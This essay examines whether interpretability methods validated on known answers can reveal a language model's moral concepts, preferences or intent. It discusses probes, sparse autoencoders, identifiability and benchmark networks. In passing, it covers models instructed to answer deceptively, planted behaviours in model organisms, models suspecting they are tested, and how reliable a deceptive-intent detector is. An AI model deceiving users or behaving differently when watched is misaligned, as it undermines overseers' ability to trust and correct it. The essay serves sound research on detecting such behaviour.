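# Can interpretability methods tested on known answers be trusted about ethics, preferences and intent?

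## What interpretability methods claim, and which ground truth can be missing

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network. The developers of a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, choose its architecture, its training text and the procedure that adjusts its internal numbers. Training, rather than the developers, produces the steps by which the model answers a question. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) observes that in almost all cases the developers do not understand those steps. Interpretability methods read or change the network's internal activity to find out what it represents and how it computes.

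Researchers often test interpretability methods where they already know the answer, for example on a small network written by hand or a model trained to keep a particular secret. They also apply these methods to questions whose answers nobody can look up, such as whether a model represents breaking a promise as wrong, prefers one task to another, or intends to mislead. How far success with known answers supports these other findings depends on what a study claims about a concept and on which fact one would need to check that claim.

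### The basic methods

Suppose a language model is given the text "The capital of France is" and continues with "Paris". The model splits the text into words or parts of words and passes these pieces through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, usually thousands, for each piece. Researchers call this list an activation. Something in these lists must lead to "Paris" rather than "Rome".

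A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from the activation. To build one for countries, a researcher collects activations from many sentences about many countries, labels each with the right country, and fits a rule that predicts the label from the activation. The rule is usually linear, which means it multiplies each number in the activation *h* by a corresponding weight in a list *w* and adds up the results. The weights for France, for example, define a direction in the space of activations, and sentences about France score high along it. Because somebody has to supply the labels, probing can find only concepts that researchers were already looking for and had defined well enough to label, as Sharkey and colleagues point out.

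In steering, the researcher adds a direction *v* to the activation *h* at some strength α, so that it becomes *h* + α*v*, and looks at what the model writes. If *v* is the average activation on sentences about Italy minus the average on sentences about France, the model might answer "Rome" when asked for the capital of France. Patching, a related method, copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Sharkey and colleagues use the same countries to show a limit of patching. Copying from the Italian prompt into the French one shows which parts of the network matter for the difference between "Rome" and "Paris", but it shows nothing about what the two prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

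A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small extra network trained without labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. A researcher then reads the texts on which a feature is active and names it, perhaps "France". The rewriting loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that inserted an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

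Activation-reading tools give their results in words. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them, such as which country the text is about. The natural-language autoencoder in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to describe an activation and a second to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that reconstruction serves as a stand-in for accuracy because nobody knows what an activation actually encodes, so nobody can check a description directly. The stand-in is imperfect, since the descriptions sometimes mention phrases that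 do not occur in the text. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites safety tests in which about half of activation oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

Researchers also test methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular behaviour, to see whether a method finds it. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that play the word game Taboo, each giving hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The trainers chose the word, so anyone can check the oracle's answer. A researcher could similarly train a model to name the wrong capital whenever a prompt mentions wine, then see which tools uncover the rule.

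### Three claims about a concept

If the country probe labels nearly all new sentences correctly, that supports the claim that the activations carry information about the country. Even for this modest claim, the score can be misleading, because a probe may do well by memorising individual words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task in which researchers give words random labels. If the probe learns the random labels just as easily, its success on the real ones is weak evidence that the activations encode the concept. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers notes a related objection, that correlations are easy to find and finding one does not guarantee that the network specifically represents the state of affairs in question.

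The claim that a model uses information is stronger than the claim that a probe can decode it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the two for a probe that tells true statements from false ones. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, factual statements about topics such as cities, inventors and chemical elements, and instructed it to answer deceptively. They used an SAE to split the activations into 16,384 features, then ranked the features in two ways: by how closely each lined up with the probe's direction, and by how strongly each affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

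The researchers then deleted features and counted the answers that changed. Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13 percent of the answers, and deleting 54 changed 27 percent. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6 percent, and deleting random ones changed 1 percent. Much of what the probe read therefore had little effect on the model's answers. This is one probe on one model, but *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports the same gap. In that study, four models all carried readable information about which broader category a concept belongs to, but the directions in one of them, Qwen3 14B, often had only weak control over the words it predicted.

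A study may go further and claim that the direction it measured represents a particular concept rather than something that tends to accompany it. Evidence that the model uses the direction is not enough to show this. When Tiwari and colleagues deleted shared features on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False", only 4 changed the other way, and the model became no more accurate. The features clearly influence the output, but they could produce this pattern either by signalling that a statement is true or by merely making the model favour the word "True".

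Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give a general reason for the difficulty. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method cannot recover either separately, because no observation distinguishes them. They also explain what different kinds of evidence can show about refusal, a model's declining of a harmful request. Successful probing shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer. Successful intervention shows that changing the activations there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusal may be one of several structures involved.

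Two further studies show how easily the last step fails. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) looked at cues that changed a model's decision. Researchers could recover structure related to the cue from the activations, but in the main analysis of three models, no measure of causal sensitivity to the cue held up against its control. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) looked at attention heads, which move information between word positions in a network. Even if a head matters for a behaviour and carries decodable information, researchers still need a matched intervention test to justify giving it a meaning.

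Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction in the activations, from its content, which is what it represents in the world. Finding a vehicle doesn't explain what makes it represent cats rather than cat-shaped things. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, suggests that activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations could in principle get the property wrong. Her example of such an error is a model that judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, where a researcher proposes that the model took "waltzes" for a verb.

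That explanation requires a right answer (that "waltzes" is a noun here), so Harding assumes that every input has a true label. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the requirement that a representation can be wrong, on the grounds that misrepresentation alone does not explain anything. But counting a model's or a probe's errors still requires true labels.

### Three kinds of ground truth

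Ground truth is an answer known independently of the method being tested. For a concept inside a model, that answer can be about what the network computes, how the concept applies in the world (is this act wrong?), or the model's own attitude (does it prefer or intend this?). A study may have ground truth for one of these but not the others.

A researcher could write the weights of a small network by hand so that it checks whether brackets match. The network adds one to a count for each opening bracket, subtracts one for each closing bracket, and accepts the string if the count never drops below zero and ends at zero. The researcher knows the computation, and the definition of matching brackets determines which strings are correct. If a probe for the count actually responds to a bracket's position in the string, the researcher can find the mistake by checking the weights, without asking about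 the network's attitude.

For questions about capital cities, researchers can check the labels in an atlas. They can also confirm that a probe predicts the right city, and test by steering whether the probe's direction changes the model's answer. But an ordinary language model learned its own way of getting from "France" to "Paris", and researchers have no independent account of that mechanism to compare with their results.

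Suppose a probe scores sentences for moral wrongness, and one sentence describes a person who breaks a promise to meet a friend in order to help a stranger whose car has broken down. The researcher labelled the act wrong, but the probe gives it a low score. The probe may have failed, or it may have correctly read a model that classifies the case differently from the researcher, whose label may itself be mistaken. For a capital city, an atlas would at least show whether the label was correct. Correlates of wrongness are also harder to rule out, because stories about wrong acts tend to mention harm, anger and broken rules. Even a perfect reading of the concept would not show the model's attitude, since a model can represent that people call an act wrong without having any tendency to avoid it.

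A model's preference between two tasks, such as writing a poem and sorting invoices, is a fact about the model. Its choices and statements are evidence of that preference, but a choice may depend on which task the prompt named first, and a statement may repeat what training rewarded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues met the same obstacle when they studied whether a model suspects it is being tested. They write that they cannot validate their readings against ground truth "because the model's underlying beliefs are unobservable". Instead, they built inputs that should raise or lower the suspicion and checked that the readings moved accordingly. This tests whether the readings behave sensibly, which is a weaker test than comparing them with a known answer. Intent is harder still to test because researchers also dispute what would count as having it.

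| Case | What the network computes | How the concept applies | The model's attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket matching, built network | Known from the weights | Fixed by definition | Does not arise |
| Capital of a country, ordinary model | Unknown | Known from an atlas | Arises only if one asks what the model believes |
| Wrongness of breaking a promise | Unknown | Disputed in many cases | Unknown, and separate from the concept |
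| Preference between two tasks | Unknown | Depends on the attitude itself | Unknown, with no agreed test |

A researcher with access to a model can inspect every weight and repeat every multiplication, but correct descriptions of the computation in terms a person can follow are rare for naturally trained networks. One small network learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) by a method based on Fourier transforms. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers understood this method only in retrospect. Barez and colleagues, surveying the field in November 2026, still write that developers build increasingly powerful systems without fully understanding how they work. Williams and colleagues doubt that each network has a single true decomposition, and suggest that different descriptions may serve different purposes. If so, the ground truth for a network's computation may have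 more than one correct version.

Value-laden tasks thus add a second difficulty. Researchers already lack an account of the mechanism when they study capitals in an ordinary language model, and when they study wrongness they also lack an agreed set of labels.

### Why moral facts would not supply the answer key

The labels for a probe of moral judgement come from people, whether or not there are moral facts. Moral realists hold that whether breaking a certain promise is wrong does not depend on what anyone thinks, so a correct label exists. But they disagree among themselves about many cases and have no instrument for measuring which label is correct. Anti-realists deny that there are such independent facts. Some of them tie moral judgements to the attitudes of a person or a community, and a researcher who accepts this must still decide whose attitudes to use. Relying on people for labels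 hardly matters where nearly everyone agrees, as about torture for amusement, but it does matter in contested cases, where a model's moral judgement would be most informative.

People can disagree even about an easier question, which value a text expresses. For *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 short Russian texts. Two of twelve annotators independently labeled each text, choosing from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, tradition, benevolence and universalism. They had a guide with definitions and examples. The two labels matched exactly for 62.4 percent of the texts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was .582. This is close to what we get by assuming ten equally common labels, where two people picking at random would agree about 10 percent of the time: (0.624 − 0.10) / (1 −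 0.10) ≈ 0.58.

The selection of texts probably inflates the result. Chetvergov and colleagues kept only texts to which two AI models had assigned the same value, then took the hundred highest-scoring texts for each value, with a limit per source. The forced choice has the opposite effect, because an annotator who saw two values in a text had to drop one. At least one of the two annotators agreed with the models' label for 950 of the 1,000 texts, which suggests that many disagreements were close calls.

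People who agree about which value is at stake can still disagree about whether an act is right. But disagreement about the value alone already limits what a probe's accuracy can show. A probe that reproduced the first annotator's labels perfectly would match the second annotator's on 62.4 percent of these texts, and the mismatches would not be evidence that it had misread the model.

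## Why success on one task need not carry over to another

A researcher without agreed labels for moral wrongness cannot score a wrongness probe directly. The case for trusting it then rests largely on how the same method did elsewhere, and the argument has three steps:

1. In domain A, where researchers know the answer, the method recovered it.
2. Domain B resembles domain A in the respects on which the method relies.
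3. So the method's output in domain B is probably right.

People often trust instruments at values where they haven't tested them. A laboratory checks a mercury thermometer in melting ice and in boiling water, then trusts it at 40 degrees, because mercury expands almost evenly over that range. Interpretability researchers have no comparable theory to show that a method that works on facts, such as the names of capital cities, will also work on moral judgments, such as whether breaking a promise is wrong.

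To measure a value such as wrongness, researchers build a new probe with the method they used for countries, rather than reusing the country probe. That method worked for countries partly because the labels were correct.

### What the two domains must share

Linear probes and steering rely on the model encoding a concept as a direction in its activations. SAEs also rely on each activation being a sum of only a few such directions. It is doubtful that moral concepts meet these conditions. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) examined directions that correlate with features such as factuality and ethics. Information relevant to the conversation could score as factual at the start and non-factual by the end, while generic information mostly kept its score. Steering along a direction could also have very different effects at different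 points in a conversation. A wrongness probe fitted on single sentences might therefore misread an act after ten turns of argument about it.

The methods also work best when few other properties vary along with the target property. Researchers can easily arrange this when comparing France with Italy, but it is much harder when comparing wrong acts with permissible ones.

The known-answer test should also address the same causal question as the later claim. Joshi and colleagues distinguish three questions: whether a probe can decode a behaviour, whether an intervention changes that behaviour on average, and whether the intervention would have changed one particular answer. Answering the first two does not settle the third. A probe that passes a test of correlation therefore may not support the claim that a model misled a user because it intended to, since that claim is about what the model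 would have written without the intention. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they found that the wording of roughly half could suggest a stronger conclusion than the method supported. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

In a known-answer task, researchers can see when a method goes wrong. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) tested contrast-consistent search, a method meant to find what a language model knows without using labels. On ordinary film reviews, it separated positive from negative ones well. The researchers then added to each prompt the opinion of an expert called Alice, chosen at random to be positive or negative. A probe trained on these prompts predicted Alice's opinion but not the sentiment of the review. The researchers could tell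 because the reviews were labelled and they had added Alice's opinions themselves. If a probe for a model's moral judgement tracked the view of a character in a story instead, researchers would have no comparable way to notice.

For values, the encoding, the correlated attributes, the causal question and the chance of noticing a failure are all in doubt. The last doubt is the most serious, because a researcher who could notice failures could learn about the other three by trial and error.

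### Several explanations can fit the same evidence

Farquhar and colleagues also proved that the criterion behind contrast-consistent search could not have ruled out Alice's opinion. The method pairs each question with the answer "yes" (*x*⁺) and the answer "no" (*x*⁻), and trains a probe *p* to make this sum as small as possible over all questions:

[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

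The first term favours probabilities that add up to one, and the second favours confident answers. If *h* is any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it contains the word "banana", coded as 1 or 0, then setting *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h* makes both terms zero, the lowest possible value. Knowledge satisfies the criterion, but so does every other yes-or-no property. Which one a trained probe picks up depends on things like how prominent it is in the activations.

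Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available observations could determine its value. Much of what interpretability tries to find seems not to be identifiable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. An input *X* is 0 or 1, two internal nodes *A* and *B* each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. To find the circuit responsible, a researcher switches off everything outside a candidate circuit and checks whether the output still equals *X*. It does for *A* alone, for *B* alone and for both together. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle which one is responsible, because *A* and *B* are the same size.

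Further interventions can rule out the wrong explanations. If the researcher sets *A* to 1 while *X* is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation "only *B* matters" predicts 0. Setting *B* to 1 instead refutes "only *A* matters" in the same way, so only the circuit with both nodes fits the results. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

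Even tiny trained networks show the same problem. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They enumerated its subnetworks and found 85 that computed the function perfectly on their own. Each of these had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for parts of the network that behaved like them under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

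The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. Méloux, Portet and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but think someone would have to show why the problem disappears at scale. I find no such demonstration in the works discussed here.

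The results so far concern searches that restrict how an explanation may map onto the network. Researchers often hold that a network implements an algorithm if its activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect in both. Most studies allow only linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if arbitrary maps are allowed, any network matches any algorithm perfectly under fairly weak assumptions, which means the test rules out nothing. In the paper's experiments, even language models with random weights reached a 100 percent match on a grammatical task that they could not perform. A researcher who suspects that a model encodes values non-linearly therefore cannot just switch to a more flexible map.

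Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass there and fail on the real goal. This is their reply to the pragmatist view that an explanation only has to predict and control behaviour. For example, "the model represents wrongness" and "the model represents what most people would object to" fit nearly all everyday examples equally well, but they lead to different predictions about a cruel practice that a whole society accepts. A user who wants moral advice about such a practice needs to know which is true. Williams and colleagues defend the use of several explanations by noting that biologists study organisms, cells and molecules without treating one level as the real one, but the competing readings of the exclusive-or network are at the same level and serve the same purpose.

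### Random networks as a control

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions shown. They had deliberately not corrected for making many comparisons at once.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues produced a similar result with BERT, an older language model, with all its weights set at random. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations for each sentence. Several principal components, the directions along which the activations varied most, correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance, even though the network was untrained. Random layers probably scramble information about the words without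 erasing it, so "wonderful" and "dreadful" still produce different activations.

Their remedy is to fit the same probe to many random copies of the network and count how many do at least as well as the trained one. With *B* random copies, the p-value is

*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

The first test compared trained BERT with 100 random copies on 1,000 review sentences. Every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none differed significantly from the random copies, although the later layers showed an upward trend. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. A third test predicted the coordinates of places from their names in a small model called Pythia-160m. The final layers clearly beat the random baseline, so a trained model can pass this control.

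Failing this test shows that the probe could have got the information from the words alone, without anything the model learned to compute. The layer may still contain the information. Reliance on words alone is a serious possibility for moral texts, because many of the labels can be guessed from words such as "stole" and "helped".

Another check is a control task, in which the probe is trained on random labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes for parts of speech. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 percent on the real labels and 92.8 percent on the random ones, so it could have memorised most of what it appeared to find. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real labels but only 71.2 percent on the random ones, which is one argument for linear probes. For studies that compare two sets of texts, *Excess Separability*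 (2026) adds another control, the strongest classifier that one can build from surface differences between the sets. A moral probe should have to beat that classifier as well. *Excess Separability* also warns that a negative result is weak evidence, because the model may encode the property in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

SAE results also need to be checked against randomised models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. They had another model describe each feature, then tested whether the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random models. But features from random models tended to respond to one or a few particular word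 pieces, while those from trained models became less tied to single pieces in later layers. Heap and colleagues also point out that an SAE may be describing a random network correctly, since such a network can preserve the structure of its input. A high score should therefore not be taken as evidence of something the model learned.

A probe that passes all these controls might still have found a learned representation of harm rather than wrongness. Comparison with random networks can show that training made a difference, but not which concept the training produced.

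### Treating an explanation as an estimate

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues propose that researchers treat explanations the way statisticians treat estimates. Researchers should state which questions about the network an explanation has to answer, which explanations they are considering, and how they measure error. The best explanation is the one with the lowest expected error over those questions. If several do equally well, researchers should report all of them. They should also report how much the result varies with the data, the random seed and their choices in the analysis.

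Joshi and colleagues similarly ask researchers to state the quantity they estimate, the interventions they allow, and the explanations their evidence cannot distinguish. For a wrongness direction, the quantity might be the change in the probability that the model calls an act wrong when a researcher adds the direction at a given strength. The interventions would be additions at one layer. The evidence might not show whether the direction represents wrongness, harm, expected disapproval or a general tendency to answer "wrong". Stated this way, the result is still useful, but it no longer looks like the discovery of the model's concept of wrongness.

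The proposal doesn't make an unidentifiable quantity identifiable. More data can narrow the uncertainty about each number without making harm and wrongness any easier to tell apart. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues also exempt exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses.

### What an alarm is worth when transfer is uncertain

How reliable a detector's alarms are in a new domain can depend on how closely that domain resembles the one where the detector was validated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector for deceptive intent caught 90 percent of deceptive cases in validation and gave false alarms on 5 percent of the others. In the new domain, 10 percent of cases are deceptive. If the detector works equally well there, 1,000 cases produce 90 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so about 67 percent of alarms (90 / 135) are correct.

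Now suppose there is only a 50 percent chance that the detector transfers. If it doesn't, it fires on 30 percent of cases whether or not they are deceptive. The chance of an alarm is then

- 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60 for a deceptive case
- 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.175 for any other case

The probability that an alarm is right falls to (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.175) ≈ 28 percent.

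The probability that a flagged case is deceptive is below 38 percent, the approximate midpoint between 67 percent for a working detector and 10 percent for a broken one, because the broken detector fires more often (in 30 percent of cases against 13.5). An alarm is therefore evidence that the detector has failed, and it lowers the chance of transfer from 50 to 31 percent. The probability that a case without an alarm is deceptive also rises, from about 1 percent to 5.

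The result depends heavily on the inputs. With a 90 percent chance of transfer, an alarm would be right about 55 percent of the time. Researchers can use validation data from the old domain to estimate the detector's error rates, but not the chance of transfer. Counting alarms in the new domain would help if they knew how common deception was there, but a detector that had learned to detect a correlate of deception might still raise alarms at about the expected rate.

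### Why failing a test counts for more than passing it

A sound method should nearly always pass an easy known-answer test, so failing one is strong evidence against the method. Passing is weaker evidence in its favor, because unsound methods often pass too.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could recover the 3,200 known directions used to build artificial activations. When some directions occurred much more often than others, as in real models, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of them, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the activations. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent when all directions were equally common but only 43 percent when they were not, so its near-perfect result did not carry over even to another artificial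 test with the same number of directions.

On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose key parts were fixed or constrained to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.73 on editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for the ordinary ones. If a largely random tool can pass a test, passing it is weak evidence that a tool has found the model's real features. Tests on planted behaviours have a related weakness. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that how easily a behaviour can be detected depends strongly on how the trainers planted it.

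A failure on artificial data is not conclusive either, because such data may be harder than real data or just different. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) offers some reassurance. Its artificial data include correlated and hierarchical features, and SAEs trained on them reproduce several patterns known from real language models. Two of these patterns are weaknesses, namely good reconstruction without good features and poor results in probing. This is more direct evidence that failures carry over to real models than that successes do.

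Methods do often generalise, though. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) transferred a refusal direction, a direction for the correctness of answers and a sentiment probe between 110 pairs of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They used a map between the two models' activations, fitted on unlabelled prompts. How much carried over depended on the prompts used to fit the map. A label-free score for how well those prompts covered the new material tracked success across more than 16,000 runs.

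This is good evidence that transfer is common and that researchers can partly predict it, even without an answer key. It is weaker evidence about values, because these experiments changed the model but kept the same concept, while moving from refusal to wrongness changes the concept. The map also preserves whatever the original direction measured, so a wrongness probe that actually tracked harm could transfer to other models and still track harm in all of them.

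## Tests on networks and data built with a known answer

To find out what a probe measures, researchers need to test it on a case where they already know the answer, and the surest way to know the answer is to build it in themselves. Some have built networks for this purpose, while others have generated sentences or artificial activations.

### Compiling a program into a network

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network that language models are based on. The compiler calculates every weight from the program, without any training.

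One of their programs takes a string of letters and computes, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the string "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program first marks each "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to each position. The compiler turns the first step into a feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately, and the second into an attention head, which combines information from several positions.

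Each variable gets its own dimensions, which nothing else in the network may use. In this example, an activation has 14 numbers: 12 hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the running fraction. A researcher who trains a probe for the running fraction therefore knows which of the 14 numbers the probe should rely on. The same compiler can produce networks that sort numbers or check whether brackets match.

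In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) objected that compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and their features never share dimensions. Researchers think trained networks store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. A method might do well on a compiled network just by picking out the nonzero parts. Lindner and colleagues had tried to make their networks more realistic by squeezing them into fewer dimensions, so that variables had to share space, but Gupta and colleagues pointed out that the parts that were entirely zero stayed zero.

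### Training a network around a chosen circuit

As an alternative, Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers, each trained to follow a circuit chosen in advance. A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a task. In 85 of the networks, the circuit comes from a program like those used with Tracr. The last network completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right answer is "Mary". Its circuit is a simplified version of one that other researchers had proposed for GPT-2, an early language model.

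The network is trained using swaps. Suppose the chosen program is the one that counts "x". The researchers run it on "xacx" but replace the marks with those from "aaaa", which are all 0, so the program outputs 0 at every position. They make the same swap in the network components assigned to hold the marks, and training penalises the network if it outputs anything other than 0s. Over many such swaps, these components come to hold the marks.

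The network can still do part of the computation elsewhere, so Gupta and colleagues added a second penalty. They swap activations in components with no assigned role and penalise any change in the output. They trained the main networks until both kinds of swap had the intended result in every validation case. The weights of the finished networks were distributed much like those of an ordinary trained network.

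Even here, the known circuit can most safely be described as correct only for swapping activations between inputs of the kind used in training. When the researchers instead set unassigned components to zero, outputs changed. The second penalty allows a component to add a constant to the computation, and zeroing removes that constant. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable anyway.

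Gupta and colleagues ran five circuit-finding methods on 16 of these networks. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than three of the others and about as well as the fourth, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Earlier comparisons, which relied on circuits worked out by hand, had found no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, but ACDC did clearly better on InterpBench (*p* ≈ 0.0004).

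Part of this ranking may be due to how the networks were made. Subnetwork probing and the basic form of attribution patching depend on gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes inside the network. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfection. A gradient-based method that does poorly on these networks might do better on one with ordinary gradients.

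### One known circuit among many natural models

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods on tasks such as arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and the sentences about Mary and John. Only one of its models has a known circuit, a network of the InterpBench type trained on the Mary and John task. The rest are ordinary language models whose circuits nobody knows.

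For that network, the score is the probability that a method ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random connection from outside it. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing gives about 0.5. For the ordinary models, the researchers measure faithfulness instead. They keep only the connections that a method ranks highest, replace the activations of everything else with those from a different input, and see how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives:

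*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(nothing))

Here *m* is the strength of the preference. When *f* is 1, the circuit behaves like the full model. The researchers average the distance between *f* and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so the best possible result is 0.

| Method | Known circuit (1 is best) | GPT-2 on the same task (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
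| Attribution patching, integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Exact patching, which measures the effect of each connection directly, produced the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 but did worse than a random ranking on the network with the known circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, and that testing connections one at a time may miss their combined effects. Attribution patching with average activations scored high on the known circuit but was mediocre on GPT-2.

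Across the ten methods with both scores, the rank correlation between the two columns is about zero, or about 0.35 without exact patching. Most methods beat a random ranking on both measures. Ten methods and a single built network are too few for a firm conclusion, but these figures give little reason to think that the method with the most faithful circuit has come closest to the true circuit.

Later work has not filled this gap. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which three teams submitted eight new circuit-finding methods. Several improved on the best earlier faithfulness scores, for instance by averaging the rankings of different methods, but none of the eight has a published score on the known circuit.

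The benchmark also tests whether methods can find a particular variable inside a model. For addition, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues guessed that models carry a one, as people do on paper. Adding 17 + 25 requires a carry, while 30 + 47 does not. If a method has found the carry variable, copying its value from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. On Llama-3.1 8B, the best method produced the expected answer 54 percent of the time on average across layers and 65 percent at the best layer. On Gemma-2 2B, the results were at chance.

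The researchers offer two explanations. The models may have no carry variable, or they may store it in a form that these methods cannot find. In a compiled network, one could check the program to see which is right. Llama has no such program to check, so the fault could lie with the method or with the guess that the model has a carry variable. A failed search for a wrongness variable would leave the same doubt.

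### Separating several known concepts

A researcher can also keep an ordinary model and control the text it reads. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated about 380,000 sentences from a grammar that set each sentence's voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They could choose how often two properties, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. Nobody can adjust how often wrongness and harm occur together in ordinary text.

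The researchers trained probes and several kinds of SAE on activations from two small models. Probes identified the concepts better than SAEs did, at least until the correlation in the training data reached 0.9, though the probes' results began to deteriorate above 0.5. One SAE design learns from the differences between pairs of sentences in which some of the concepts change, and its results stayed steady even at a perfect correlation.

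By the usual measures, the SAE features looked clean. Most responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over about ten features. Mueller, Lee and colleagues then steered with the feature that best matched each concept and used probes on the model's last layer to see what changed. They defined the selectivity of a feature as

selectivity = |change in the target concept| / sum of |changes in all other concepts|

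If steering towards past tense changed only the tense, the denominator would be close to zero and the score very high. The SAEs' average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, so the side effects together outweighed the intended effect. Because the denominator adds up the effects on several concepts, many small side effects can produce a low score. The researchers also set each feature to five times its highest natural value, and gentler steering might be more selective. A few features did much better than the average, with a best score of 1.29.

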